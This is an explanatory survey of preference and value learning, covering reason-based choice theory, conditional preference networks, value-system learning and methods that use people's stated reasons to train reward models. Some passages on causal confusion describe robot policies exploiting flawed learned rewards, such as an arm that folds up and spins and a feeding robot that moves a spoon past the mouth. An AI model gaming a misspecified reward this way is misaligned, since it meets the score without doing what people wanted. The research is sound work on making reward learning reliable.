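Beliefs about consequences don't explain every preference. Someone can know exactly what two cakes are like and still prefer one on Monday and the other on Friday. This is hard to explain with standard decision theory, because it treats preferences over fully described outcomes as fixed.

Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, let those preferences change with the person's reasons. They define a motivating reason as a proposition that may affect how the person ranks the options it is true of, such as "this cake is sweet". The set $M$ contains all the reasons that motivate the person at a given moment. The person also has a weighing relation, written $\geq$ below, which ranks combinations of reasons. Together these determine what the person prefers:

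$$x \succsim_M y \ \text{ if and only if } \ \{R \in M : R \text{ is true of } x\} \geq \{R \in M : R \text{ is true of } y\}$$

A person likes $x$ at least as much as $y$ if the motivating reasons true of $x$ form at least as good a combination as those true of $y$.

In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2012) give the example of four cakes that differ in whether they are sweet and whether they are healthy. Suppose a person ranks sweet and healthy first, then healthy only, then sweet only, then neither. Their preferences among the cakes then depend on which of these properties they have in mind.

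| Properties in mind | Ranking of the cakes |
|---|---|
| Sweetness and healthiness | Sweet healthy, then plain healthy, then sweet unhealthy, then plain unhealthy |
| Sweetness only | The two sweet cakes tie for first place, and the two plain ones tie for last |
| Healthiness only | The two healthy cakes tie for first place, and the two unhealthy ones tie for last |
| Neither | All four tie |

A person's choice can change while their weighing relation stays the same. For example, a person might be choosing between a plain, healthy cake and a sweet, unhealthy one. If they consider both health and sweetness, they compare "healthy" with "sweet" and pick the plain cake. If they consider only sweetness, they have no property of the plain cake to compare with "sweet", so they pick the sweet one.

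This is one way to explain the reluctant smoker. At home, the smoker thinks of both the pleasure of smoking and the harm to health, and wants to quit. At the kiosk, the smoker thinks only of the pleasure. Dietrich and List describe someone fighting an alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar because they foresee that the appeal of wine would take over once they were inside. The explanation works less well for a smoker who thinks about lung cancer while paying for the packet.

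It also distinguishes the reluctant smoker from the misinformed one. The misinformed smoker's preference changes after learning a fact, and people don't usually unlearn a fact overnight. A change of attention can reverse several times a day. Dietrich and List point out that this switching back and forth is very hard to explain if economists treat every change of preference as a response to new information.

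Their theory rests on two axioms. If the same motivating reasons are true of two options, the person is indifferent between them. And if new reasons start to motivate the person but are true of neither option, the preference between those two stays as it was. Dietrich and List prove that people who satisfy both axioms are exactly those whose preferences, in every state of mind, come from a single weighing relation. (The proof assumes that if two sets of reasons can each motivate the person, so can the reasons they share.)

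The second axiom has an apparent counterexample. Someone prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant. They then start to care whether there is Bordeaux with dinner, which puts them in a more refined mood, and they now prefer the vegan restaurant. Neither place serves wine, so the new reason is true of neither. Dietrich and List answer that another reason, "the food is sophisticated", must have started to motivate the person at the same time, and it is true of the vegan restaurant. That may well be right, but if a defender can always add another reason after the fact, no observation could count against the axiom.

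Attention can also account for differences of motive. Suppose two players each choose whether to cooperate. Both get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. Each player adds up the payoffs they notice. Players who notice only their own points do better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. For players who notice everyone's points, the total is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does, so cooperating always raises the total. Stanley and colleagues gave selfish and generous people different weights, but here both have the same weighing relation and differ only in what they notice.

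People can notice features of the situation as well as of the option. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, describe a polite dinner guest who likes large fruit but avoids taking the last of any kind. Offered two small apples and one big banana, she takes an apple. If the host adds a second big banana, she takes a banana. No fixed ranking of fruit fits both choices, but a weighing relation does if "not the last of its kind" is among her reasons. Another guest is just as polite until he smells chocolate. When the basket also contains a small chocolate-covered pear, he stops caring about politeness and takes the big banana.

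The same paper argues that properties help with prediction. A ranking built from past choices covers only the options in it. If a learner knows that someone chose teaching over banking because teaching contributes to society, it has some basis for predicting how that person will judge nursing.

### Preferences that depend on other choices

Some preferences depend on what else the person decides, like the earlier one between wood for heating and bricks for a shelter. Conditional preference networks, which Boutilier and other computer scientists described in a 2004 paper, can represent this kind of dependence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also mention them as one way to represent incomplete preferences.

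A conditional preference network is a diagram with an arrow from each choice to any choice that depends on it. For each choice, a table lists what the person prefers under each condition, other things being equal. Suppose the person with the wood and bricks also has to decide where to keep them.

| Choice | Condition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Project | None | Shelter over heating |
| Material | Building a shelter | Bricks over wood |
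| Material | Heating a room | Wood over bricks |
| Storage | The material is wood | Shed over yard |
| Storage | The material is bricks | Yard over shed |

The diagram has an arrow from project to material and another from material to storage. The eight possible plans make 28 pairs, and these five preferences are enough to rank 27 of those pairs. We rank them by moving from plan to plan, changing one choice at a time. The best plan is a shelter, with bricks stored in the yard. Moving the bricks to the shed makes the plan worse, and then replacing them with wood makes it worse again.

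The remaining pair is a wooden shelter with the wood left out in the yard and a heating plan with the wood in the shed. The shelter is the better project but has the wrong material and storage, while the heating plan is the worse project but has everything else right. No series of changes, each for the worse, leads from either plan to the other, so the network does not rank them. To determine which the person prefers, a learner has to use some other method.

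The network is compact, but it holds less information than Miriam's causal model. It links heating with wood but doesn't include the fact that wood burns. If a shop offers the person coal, a learner with only the network cannot tell whether they would want it for heating. It could tell if it had the information that the person wants warmth and that coal burns. The network also doesn't record how strong each preference is.

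### Values that no common scale can measure

The person may clearly prefer one of the two unranked plans, but the five statements don't give the learner enough information to tell which. Sometimes the person has no ranking either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Philosophers call values incommensurable when no common scale can measure them, and political freedom and material security may be such a pair.

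Being unable to rank two options is different from finding them equally good. Suppose the richer country adds a small relocation grant. The grant would decide the choice for someone who found the two options exactly equal, but someone torn between freedom and security would probably still be torn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this inability to rank options a preferential gap, and they cite experiments which found that some people's preferences have such gaps.

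An ordinary utility function cannot represent a gap, since of any two numbers either one is larger or they are equal. Nor can de Font-Reaulx's formula, which adds everything up into one total. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that researchers instead model a decision in three stages, which they call Evaluate, Commensurate, Decide:

- In the first stage, the person judges the options separately by each value that matters to them. One judgement ranks the two countries by political freedom and another ranks them by material security.
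- The person then tries to combine these judgements into an overall ranking. This is the commensurating stage, and it may leave some options unranked.
- Finally, the person picks a course of action on the basis of whatever ranking they have reached.

People can combine values without adding them up. Someone might give freedom absolute priority, so that no amount of money could make up for losing any of it. Someone else might rule out every country where their children could go hungry, then choose the freest of the rest. A model that keeps the stages separate can represent these two people differently even when they move to the same country.

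The evaluating stage can involve a lot of thought. A person judging whether an action is helpful has to work out what someone else is trying to do and whether the action helped them do it. Judging whether a research paper is novel requires comparing it with what the field already knows. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore doubt that a learner could treat values such as helpfulness as simple measurable features. They suggest that language models, which have learned from text how people use evaluative words, could supply rough versions of these judgements.

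They don't claim that people go through all three stages every time, since a familiar choice may be pure habit. A learner could in principle also run the stages backwards, from decisions to values, but they warn that decisions alone may contain too little information for this. For example, the torn migrant has to live somewhere, so a learner that treats every choice as a preference will record a ranking the migrant never arrived at.

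### What a value means and how much it matters

Two people can disagree about a plan because they define fairness differently, or because they agree on what is fair but care about it to different degrees. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) built a learner that handles these two differences separately. For each value, it learns a "grounding", a function that scores how well a course of action serves that value. It then learns how much weight a person gives to each value.

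Their example compares two driving routes on two values, efficiency and sustainability. The route through the city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability. The motorway takes slightly longer but uses much less fuel, and scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability gets totals of −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the motorway, and so takes the motorway, although the city route is more efficient. If the driver gives efficiency three times the weight instead, the totals become −7.4 and −7.5, and the driver goes through the city, even though the meaning of the two values has not changed.

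The learner gets the meanings of the values from experts, who compare pairs of routes on one value at a time and indicate how much the routes differ on it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prefer such comparisons to examples of ideal behaviour, which show only the best option and not how the others compare. The learner then uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer the weights from what a person does.

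The first test of the method used simulated firefighters with two values, professionalism, meaning good firefighting practice, and proximity, meaning saving lives at all costs. Evacuating people from a fierce fire serves proximity well but may violate good practice because it puts the firefighter at risk. After training on 10,000 comparisons for each value, the learner inferred how much weight each of six firefighters gave to the two values. Every inferred weight was within 0.002 of the true one, and the learner predicted over 99% of the firefighters' preferences between random pairs of action sequences.

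These conditions favoured the learner. It had access to each firefighter's complete policy, meaning the exact probability of every action in every situation, whereas a real observer would see only a sample of behaviour. The firefighters also combined their values by a weighted sum, as the learner assumed.

The second test used part of Shanghai's road network and three values: sustainability, comfort and efficiency. One simulated driver had weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67 for them. The learner estimated the weights as 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447, wrongly giving some weight to sustainability. Yet it reproduced the driver's routes and predicted 95% of the driver's preferences between random pairs of routes, because fast roads in this network also save fuel, so different weights on efficiency and sustainability lead to the same routes. The mistake would matter if the city opened a fast road that used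 a lot of fuel.

Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to groups in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner uses the same meaning of each value for everyone and clusters people who weight the values similarly. It keeps collecting new comparisons as it learns how each cluster would behave. They tested it on 15 simulated firefighters with five sets of weights and on 28 simulated car drivers with 14 sets.

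The firefighters' cluster weights matched their individual preferences in 97% of comparisons, and the drivers' matched in 91%. The closest competing method reached 92% for firefighters and 89% for drivers. But the learner sorted the drivers into only four to six clusters, so it treated many drivers with different weights as alike. It also learned some meanings better than others, matching the drivers in 88% of comparisons on safety and 75% on comfort.

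Both studies assume that people nearly agree on what each value means. In the work on individuals, though, some people take fairness to mean a balance of give and take, while others take it to mean an equal share of the work. A learner that assumes one meaning could mistake this disagreement for a difference in how much people care about fairness. Both studies also use weighted sums, which always produce a ranking and so cannot represent the torn migrant. The values form a flat list with no links between them, so the learner cannot record that someone cares about efficiency only to get home to their children.

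### When the links rest on false beliefs

Miriam's neighbour dreads flu as much as she does but believes the vaccine raises the risk from 0.4 to 0.5. By de Font-Reaulx's formula, vaccination is worth −10 to the neighbour, so the neighbour refuses it. A learner that assumed the neighbour knew the true risks would need another explanation for the refusal, perhaps that the neighbour doesn't mind flu.

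The learner therefore needs the neighbour's probabilities to explain what the neighbour does, and the best available probabilities to work out what would actually prevent flu. With both, it can infer that the neighbour wants to stay well but has chosen a poor way to do so. De Font-Reaulx raises the separate question of what an assistant should then do, using the example of a smoker with false beliefs, and leaves it open.

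The other structures also have trouble with false beliefs. The weighing formula uses an option's actual properties, so if someone wrongly thinks a cake is healthy, a learner would have to use the properties they believe it has instead. If a driver cares about sustainability but wrongly thinks the city route saves fuel, a value-system learner would infer that the driver doesn't care about sustainability.

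### Wants with no further reason

If we explain one want by another, we eventually reach a want that no other want explains. David Hume observed that a man who exercises will say he does it to stay healthy, and that he wants to be healthy because sickness is painful, but he can give no reason for hating pain. In the formula, this last want appears in the term $r(o)$, and a learner cannot infer it from a more basic one.

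How much the links help therefore depends on how many things people want for their own sake. De Font-Reaulx argues that human wants as varied as fast cars, national holidays, the survival of the tiger and a goal for Liverpool have an orderly underlying structure. Part of the evidence is that people can predict what strangers want. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, since it would threaten things the cousin surely values, such as health.

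But someone could make the same prediction just from knowing that most people dislike scorpions. De Font-Reaulx also cites neuroscience studies in which the brain appears to calculate expected value. These support the idea that people derive some wants from others, but they don't show that the basic wants are few. If someone has no further reason for wanting tigers to survive, a learner could know all about that person's health, family and finances and never guess that want.

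The proposal is most convincing for large catastrophes. An unprecedented disaster would still destroy health, homes and families, so a learner that knew people valued these things could predict that they would not want it. Catastrophes also worry de Font-Reaulx most, because they are where a powerful system could do the most damage.

### Can data show which structure is right?

A richer structure gives the learner more to get wrong. Adding reasons and links creates new ambiguities without removing the one that Armstrong and Mindermann proved. For example, Miriam and Omar both had the injection, but their choice doesn't show which of them was thinking of flu.

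Dietrich and List show how a lack of variety in the options can hide how someone weighs their reasons. Suppose every car on the market has exactly two of three properties: a Hummer is fast and big, a sports Beetle is fast and green, and a family hybrid is big and green. A buyer's weighing relation could then be circular, with "fast" above "big", "big" above "green", and "green" above "fast". The buyer would still rank the cars consistently in every state of mind, because no car has just one of the properties. If the market also offered a car with none of the properties and cars that were only fast, only big or only green, the weighing relation could not be circular, because a buyer with all three properties in mind would have to rank these cars consistently.

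Ten properties can form up to 1,024 combinations, and most people will never face more than a small share of them. The weighing relation is unique only for combinations that occur in the real options being compared. A learner can fill the gaps by assuming that properties contribute independently, so if a person prefers a big red car to a small red one, they also prefer a big blue car to a small blue one. Dietrich and List do not assume this in general, because the effect of one property may depend on which others are present.

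Attention is even harder to infer. If someone picks the plain healthy cake on Monday and the sweet unhealthy one on Friday, they may have forgotten about healthiness on Friday, or they may have considered it on both days but also wanted an end-of-week treat on Friday. Dietrich and List acknowledge that an observer can infer which properties matter to someone only after watching them choose, and that the answer depends on which properties the observer thought to list. An observer who lists enough properties can explain almost any behaviour.

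They reply that the theory becomes testable once a researcher adds further assumptions. For example, if people never have more than three properties in mind, their preferences in any one state of mind can have at most eight levels, because three properties form only eight combinations. Someone who consistently sorted cakes into nine levels while in one state of mind would refute that assumption. A researcher could also specify in advance which situations bring which properties to mind, such as that the smell of chocolate stops people from thinking about politeness, and then check this against new choices.

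Better data would help too. New options can separate properties that usually go together, as a fast road with high fuel use would have done in Shanghai. The learners that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues built did well on meanings largely because each comparison was labelled with the value at stake, so they did not have to infer meanings from ordinary choices. Asking Omar why he had his injection would similarly give a learner his reason directly, and sooner than waiting for his employer to withdraw the bonus.

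## Does telling a learning system the reasons improve what it learns?

In experiments, robots and chatbots have often learned more when researchers gave them reasons along with choices, as Omar might by adding "I wanted the bonus". But the gains depend heavily on how the system uses the reason, and in several experiments something other than the reason could explain them.

### Size or colour?

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough for toys. In every comparison, the person chooses between the arm picking up a large red box and the arm picking up a small blue one, and prefers the large red one.

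Suppose a reward model gives a box $w_s$ points for being large and $w_c$ points for being red. Comparisons between a large red box and a small blue one depend only on the sum $w_s + w_c$, which is the large red box's lead. A later choice between a large blue box and a small red one depends on the difference $w_s - w_c$. By the Bradley-Terry formula, three models that fit the training data equally well then give three different answers to the later choice.

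| Points for size | Points for red | Probability of preferring large red to small blue | Probability of preferring large blue to small red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 95% | 50% |
| 0 | 3 | 95% | 5% |

This is an example of causal confusion, in which a model learns to rely on something that only accompanies what matters. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) mentions a case from the video game CoinRun. The coin was always on the right during training, so an agent could learn to run right instead of learning to get the coin.

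More data of the same kind does not help. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons, which they labelled automatically using each task's predefined "true" reward function. In one task, a simulated arm had to reach a target. The reward model classified 97% of new comparisons correctly, but an arm trained on its scores learned to fold up and spin. It succeeded in only 10% of attempts, against 83% for an arm trained on the true reward.

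In another task, a robot had to feed someone with a spoon. Nearly all the examples showed the spoon approaching from in front of the face, so the reward model learned to give higher scores the further the spoon moved in that direction. The robot then moved the spoon past the mouth and towards the back of the head. The model had passed its test because the test comparisons contained the same coincidence as the training ones. A robot that searches for high scores soon finds situations where the coincidence no longer holds.

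One comparison between a large blue box and a small red one would do much to separate size from colour, but only someone who already suspected a problem with colour would think to add it. A person who says "because it's bigger" gives the same information without having to know what the model might confuse.

### How ReCouPLe uses a reason

Hwang and colleagues built a method called ReCouPLe, which takes a short rationale with each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". A language model that stays fixed during training turns this rationale into a list of numbers, the vector $\psi$, and turns a description of the task into another vector, $\theta$. A second network, the only part that learns, turns each recording $\tau$ of the robot's behaviour into a vector $\phi(\tau)$. The reward for a recording is

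$$r(\tau) = \phi(\tau)\cdot\theta$$

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. ReCouPLe then splits the recording's vector into a part that points in the same direction as the rationale and a remainder at right angles to it:

$$\phi_\parallel(\tau) = \frac{\phi(\tau)\cdot\psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi \qquad\qquad \phi_\perp(\tau) = \phi(\tau) - \phi_\parallel(\tau)$$

The reward splits in the same way, into $r_\parallel$, which the rationale explains, and $r_\perp$, which it doesn't.

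In a small example with two-number vectors, $\psi = (1, 0)$ and $\theta = (0.8, 0.6)$. The person prefers recording A to recording B because the cube in A is larger.

| Stage of training | Recording | $\phi$ | $r_\parallel$ | $r_\perp$ | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | A | (1, 3) | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Early | B | (1, 1) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Late | A | (2.5, 1) | 2.0 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
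| Late | B | (1, 1) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

An ordinary reward model would be equally good at either stage, since A leads by 1.2 both times. But early in training the whole lead comes from the remainder, which could be colour. ReCouPLe moves the lead into the part that the rationale explains, by minimising a weighted sum of three penalties:

- The reason loss is $-\log\sigma\big(r_\parallel(A) - r_\parallel(B)\big)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. It is the usual Bradley-Terry penalty, applied only to the part of the reward that the rationale explains. In the example it falls from 0.69 to 0.26.
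- The consistency loss is $\big(r_\perp(A) - r_\perp(B)\big)^2$, which penalises any difference in the remainder. It falls from 1.44 to 0.
- The ratio penalty applies only when $r_\parallel$ makes up more than a set share of the reward. It stops the network from putting everything into that part.

A looser version of ReCouPLe lets the remainders differ, as long as the difference in $r_\parallel$ is greater. It suits data in which people have many different reasons and the recordings differ in many ways.

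These formulas don't specify that "larger" refers to size. If the larger cube were red in every recording, the network could satisfy all three penalties by storing redness in the direction of $\psi$. The method therefore needs the same rationale to appear in tasks that don't share such a coincidence. If the larger cube is red in one task and blue in another, and the rationale is "the cube is larger" in both, redness no longer fits the rationale.

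### Tests with swapped colours

Hwang and colleagues tested the method in a simulator with two cubes on a table. During training, the larger cube was always red when the robot had to pick it up and always blue when the robot had to place it in a bin. Each task came with 1,000 comparisons. The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often each reward model still gave the higher score to the recording with the larger cube. They also ran a version with two further tasks, pushing and pulling. These are some of the results, averaged over three training runs:

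| Training method | Picking, two tasks | Placing, two tasks | Picking, four tasks | Pulling, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task at a time, no reasons | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| All tasks together, no reasons | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| All tasks together, reasons as an extra target | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| ReCouPLe, looser version | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.87 |

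With the original colours, every method scored at least 0.94 on picking and placing. After the swap, a model trained on picking alone scored 0.54, barely better than guessing. Training on both tasks without reasons raised this to 0.60, and the strict version of ReCouPLe reached 0.82.

The method in the third row used the same reasons as ReCouPLe and trained the model to score the preferred recording higher on the stated reason. But it did nothing to stop the overall reward from depending on colour, and it reached only 0.62. The methods without reasons also received the words "the larger cube" in the task description. So most of the improvement came from requiring the stated reason to account for the preference, and very little came from the words themselves.

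Training on more varied tasks gave some of the same benefit as reasons. With four tasks, training without reasons reached 0.71 on picking, and ReCouPLe's lead shrank from 22 points to about 7. On pulling, ReCouPLe did worse than the alternatives. Its strict version scored 0.860, compared with 0.913 for the method that used reasons as an extra target and 0.907 for joint training without reasons.

ReCouPLe did not need a reason for every comparison. In the two-task setting, the strict version still scored 0.78 on picking when only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons. With a reason for every comparison but only 200 comparisons per task, it scored 0.73, while joint training without reasons scored 0.69 with 2,000.

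The advantage was greater when the models saw camera images instead of a list of each cube's size, colour and position. In a test with two tasks, picking and pushing, the model trained without reasons scored 0.17 on picking after the swap, which means it usually favoured the small cube of the familiar colour. ReCouPLe scored 0.71.

### A new task, and reasons from a program

A second set of experiments tested whether what a model learned from reasons would carry over to a task it had never seen. The training tasks were pushing a puck to a goal, pushing it past a wall, and picking it up and placing it beyond a wall. The new task was picking it up and placing it with no wall. Joint training without reasons gave 55% accuracy on comparisons in the new task, while the strict version of ReCouPLe gave 66% and the looser version 63%. Both versions did slightly worse on one of the training tasks,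 pushing past a wall, where they scored 0.84 and 0.82, against 0.89 without reasons.

Hwang and colleagues' program wrote all of these reasons. In the cube tasks, it attached the same true sentence to every comparison. In the puck tasks, it used the true reward, a sum of parts such as grip and distance to the goal. It calculated how much each part contributed to the preferred recording's lead, then chose a reason at random, with larger contributions more likely to be chosen. If grip contributed 2 points and distance 1, it would cite grip 73% of the time.

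The program therefore never gave a reason unrelated to the preference, unlike the corrupt finance minister, who cited child obesity. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes reliable rationales and that real ones may be noisy. The experiments show what a learner can gain from true reasons, but not how often people's reasons are true.

### Turning a reason into new comparisons

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, had already found a simpler way to use a reason. Their main example is mushroom foraging, where a chef may care about flavour while a collector wants an exotic appearance. People say which of two mushrooms they prefer overall, and which mushroom's colour, shape or weight they prefer. The reward model learns from both kinds of answer at once.

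They also ask people which features mattered to their choice, and infer that the features a person leaves out did not matter. If someone prefers a large red box to a small blue one and mentions only size, the method swaps the colours and adds the missing comparison to the training data, in which the large blue box beats the small red one. If the person leaves out three features, swapping them in every combination gives seven new comparisons from one answer.

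But people don't always mention everything that matters to them. Suppose someone prefers a flat because it's close to work and doesn't mention that it's also cheaper. The method would swap the rents and record that this person prefers a close, expensive flat to a distant, cheap one, which may be false. Peng and colleagues also assume that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. They point out that someone may prefer a football to a basketball without having a view on bounciness or colour.

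In tests on mushroom foraging and flight booking, the method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than ordinary preference labels required. Combining comparisons with inferred irrelevance worked better than using either alone. In a user study, the extra questions did not significantly increase people's effort. But the method needs a list of features in advance, which is available for mushrooms but not for most things people care about. ReCouPLe avoids this requirement by accepting reasons in ordinary language.

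### Reasons from human annotators

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), human annotators compared 350 pairs of routes by a simulated off-road robot, picked the better route in each pair and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" and "smoothness". The reward model had to predict both the pick and the reasons from the same internal representation, so training favoured representations that encoded the features people cited.

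The researchers then trained robots on a mixture of the ordinary task reward and the learned human reward. Three people compared the resulting routes without knowing which method had produced them. Nayak and colleagues also tried a penalty, unrelated to reasons, that keeps the learned reward small and stops it from jumping from one moment to the next. The table gives results for weights of 0.1 and 0.2 on the human reward. "Success" is the share of runs that reached the goal without a collision, and "approval" is the share of comparisons in which the raters chose that method's route.

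| What the reward model learned from | Success, weight 0.1 | Approval, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Approval, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 66.7% | 33.1% | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Preferences and reasons | 73.3% | 65.4% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Preferences and smoothing penalty | 75.0% | 68.3% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Preferences, reasons and smoothing penalty | 78.3% | 67.2% | 73.3% | 80.0% |

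Adding reasons to preferences doubled approval at one weight and nearly tripled it at the other, but the smoothing penalty did at least as well without any information about why people chose as they did. With the penalty in place, adding reasons raised success by 3 points at the lower weight and cut it by 8 at the higher one, and approval barely changed.

A likely explanation is that a reward model with only about 315 training comparisons easily learns the wrong thing, and almost any extra constraint makes it more reliable. The reasons may still have helped. Robots trained with both reasons and the penalty kept further from obstacles than those trained with the penalty alone, and safe clearance was one of the reasons annotators could give. With three raters and a handful of simulated scenes, the study is too small to show how much of the benefit was specific to reasons.

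### From reasons to written principles

Some chatbot developers train their models on a constitution, a list of written principles such as "respect human autonomy". *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) presents a method for deriving such a list from people's picks. A language model generates principles that might explain the picks, and the method keeps those that best predict the picks.

Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, object that many principles can explain the same choice. In their example, a user tells a chatbot "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response asks the user to rephrase this in English, and a longer one asks what the two strange words mean. The annotator preferred the longer response and wrote that the shorter one seemed snarky and dismissive. A language model given only the choice might conclude instead that people like detail.

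Grounded Constitutional AI starts from reasons that annotators wrote down. A language model rewrites each reason as a general principle, the method groups similar principles, and the language model summarises each group. The method then keeps the summaries that best predict people's choices. It also draws principles from the PRISM survey, in which people described the values they thought AI should follow. The final constitution has ten principles, five from each source.

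Bell and colleagues showed 51 people this grounded constitution and one derived from the same picks without reasons. For personal use, 41 preferred the grounded constitution and 10 preferred the other. The result was almost the same when the researchers asked which should govern AI for the whole US population. Forty-three people rated the grounded constitution higher on moral grounding, and 2 rated it lower.

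This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasons, because the grounded constitution also drew on the survey. The other constitution is almost entirely about clear, detailed answers. All 70 responses that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the grounded one, and these themes came mostly from the survey. Words related to fairness appeared in 11.5% of the survey's statements but only 0.7% of the annotators' reasons. To isolate the effect of reasons, researchers would have to compare a constitution derived from picks alone with one derived from picks and reasons, without using the survey for either.

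The advantage also disappeared when another 50 people rated principles one at a time. They showed no clear preference between principles from the two lists and rated those derived without reasons as slightly fairer. Bell and colleagues conclude that people value how a constitution's principles fit together. That may be so, but people may also need to see a whole list to notice that it doesn't mention harm.

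Bell and colleagues then trained a small language model on each constitution. The two models performed about equally on standard tests of knowledge and social bias. On 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the grounded model's responses and 37% of the other model's. The survey is again at least as likely to have caused this difference as the annotators' reasons are.

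### Conversations that help people define a value

All of these methods assume the person already has a reason to give. Someone who wants a robot to be "respectful" may not have decided what that means for a robot. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that helps people work it out. A user watches a few examples of an agent's behaviour and explains whether each is respectful. A language model then lists features the user may be relying on and suggests others to consider. The user replies, can revise the earlier explanations, and finally judges an example the system is unsure about. A language model with the whole conversation in its prompt then acts as that user's reward model.

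In the first study, 21 people judged an agent that picks apples on a small grid divided into four orchards, each with its own owner. Each person had a conversation with the system, which might suggest that they were judging respect by whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, and ask whether it also mattered if the agent stole apples or picked up litter. They then labelled 50 new scenes.

The personal reward models agreed with people's labels 68% of the time, counting respectful and disrespectful scenes equally. A version that used people's explanations but not the reflective part of the conversation scored 59%. Small neural networks, each trained on 30 labels from one person, also scored 59%, whereas the conversation had required only four examples. A single network trained on everyone's labels scored 48%, no better than guessing, because people's definitions differed so much. Participants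 relied on 12 features in total, and only one pair used the same set.

The second study asked nine people how a self-driving car should act when it can't avoid a crash. The full system scored 65%, against 53% without reflection. But people agreed with one another more on this topic, and a small network trained on 30 of a person's labels scored 79%, so labeling would have worked better for anyone willing to label 30 scenes.

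It is hard to tell what the reflection contributed. Blair, Larson and Law (2024) report in an earlier paper on the same experiments, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, that every participant went through the full conversation. To simulate a system without reflection, they withheld the later parts of the conversation from the reward model, so the full system had more information about each person.

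In interviews after the first study, several participants said the system's suggestions had also led them to revise or expand their idea of respect. They labelled the test scenes after this, so a model given only their earlier explanations was predicting the labels of people whose definitions had since changed. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the system's influence on the definitions it was meant to learn. Blair and colleagues regard this influence as a strength, because they think people construct their preferences in new situations rather than recalling ones they already hold. If so, a suggestion may help someone form a view they are glad to have, but it may also lead them to adopt a view that came from the system.

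### Finding the reasons without asking

Asking for reasons takes people's time, and most existing datasets contain only picks. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) look for the features behind those picks automatically. They represent the difference between the two chatbot responses in each pair as numbers. A network called a sparse autoencoder learns to describe each difference using about four of 32 features. A language model puts each feature into words, such as "uses emojis", and a statistical model estimates how much that feature raises or lowers a response's chance of being picked.

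Movva and colleagues applied this method to seven datasets. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the features predicted people's picks with a score of 0.67, against 0.77 for an ordinary reward model that gives no explanation. In one dataset, some annotators had also explained their picks in notes. These notes weren't used to find the features, so they provide an independent check. Across 5,000 comparisons, 60% of the notes matched at least one feature the method had found in that pair, compared with 33% for features chosen at random from the rest.

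Movva and colleagues note that their features correlate with people's choices but may not cause them. In one dataset, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so a general dislike of the topic is unlikely to explain the drop. The researchers read the examples and found that the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability, so people were probably marking down irrelevant advice. A reward model trained on this data could learn to penalise the topic even when a user asks about it.

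Causal confusion therefore affects inferred reasons too. If every large box in a dataset is red, no analysis of the picks can show whether people wanted large boxes or red ones. Someone who says "because it's bigger" adds information that the dataset doesn't contain.

Inferred features are still useful for finding problems. On LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, voters strongly disliked refusals, including refusals of dangerous requests. Movva and colleagues reversed the votes in the 1,000 clearest cases and trained a reward model on the changed data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 9% to 46% (guessing would score 25%), and its other abilities did not get worse. Reversing votes overrules the voters, however, and a developer needs a further argument to justify that.

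Researchers can test causes directly when they are explaining a reward model's choices rather than a person's. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to suggest why a reward model scored one answer above another. If the suggestion is, for example, "it uses friendly language", another language model adds friendly language to the losing answer and removes it from the winning one. The suggestion passes if the losing answer's score rises and the winning answer's score falls. The explainer is then trained further on the suggestions that passed.

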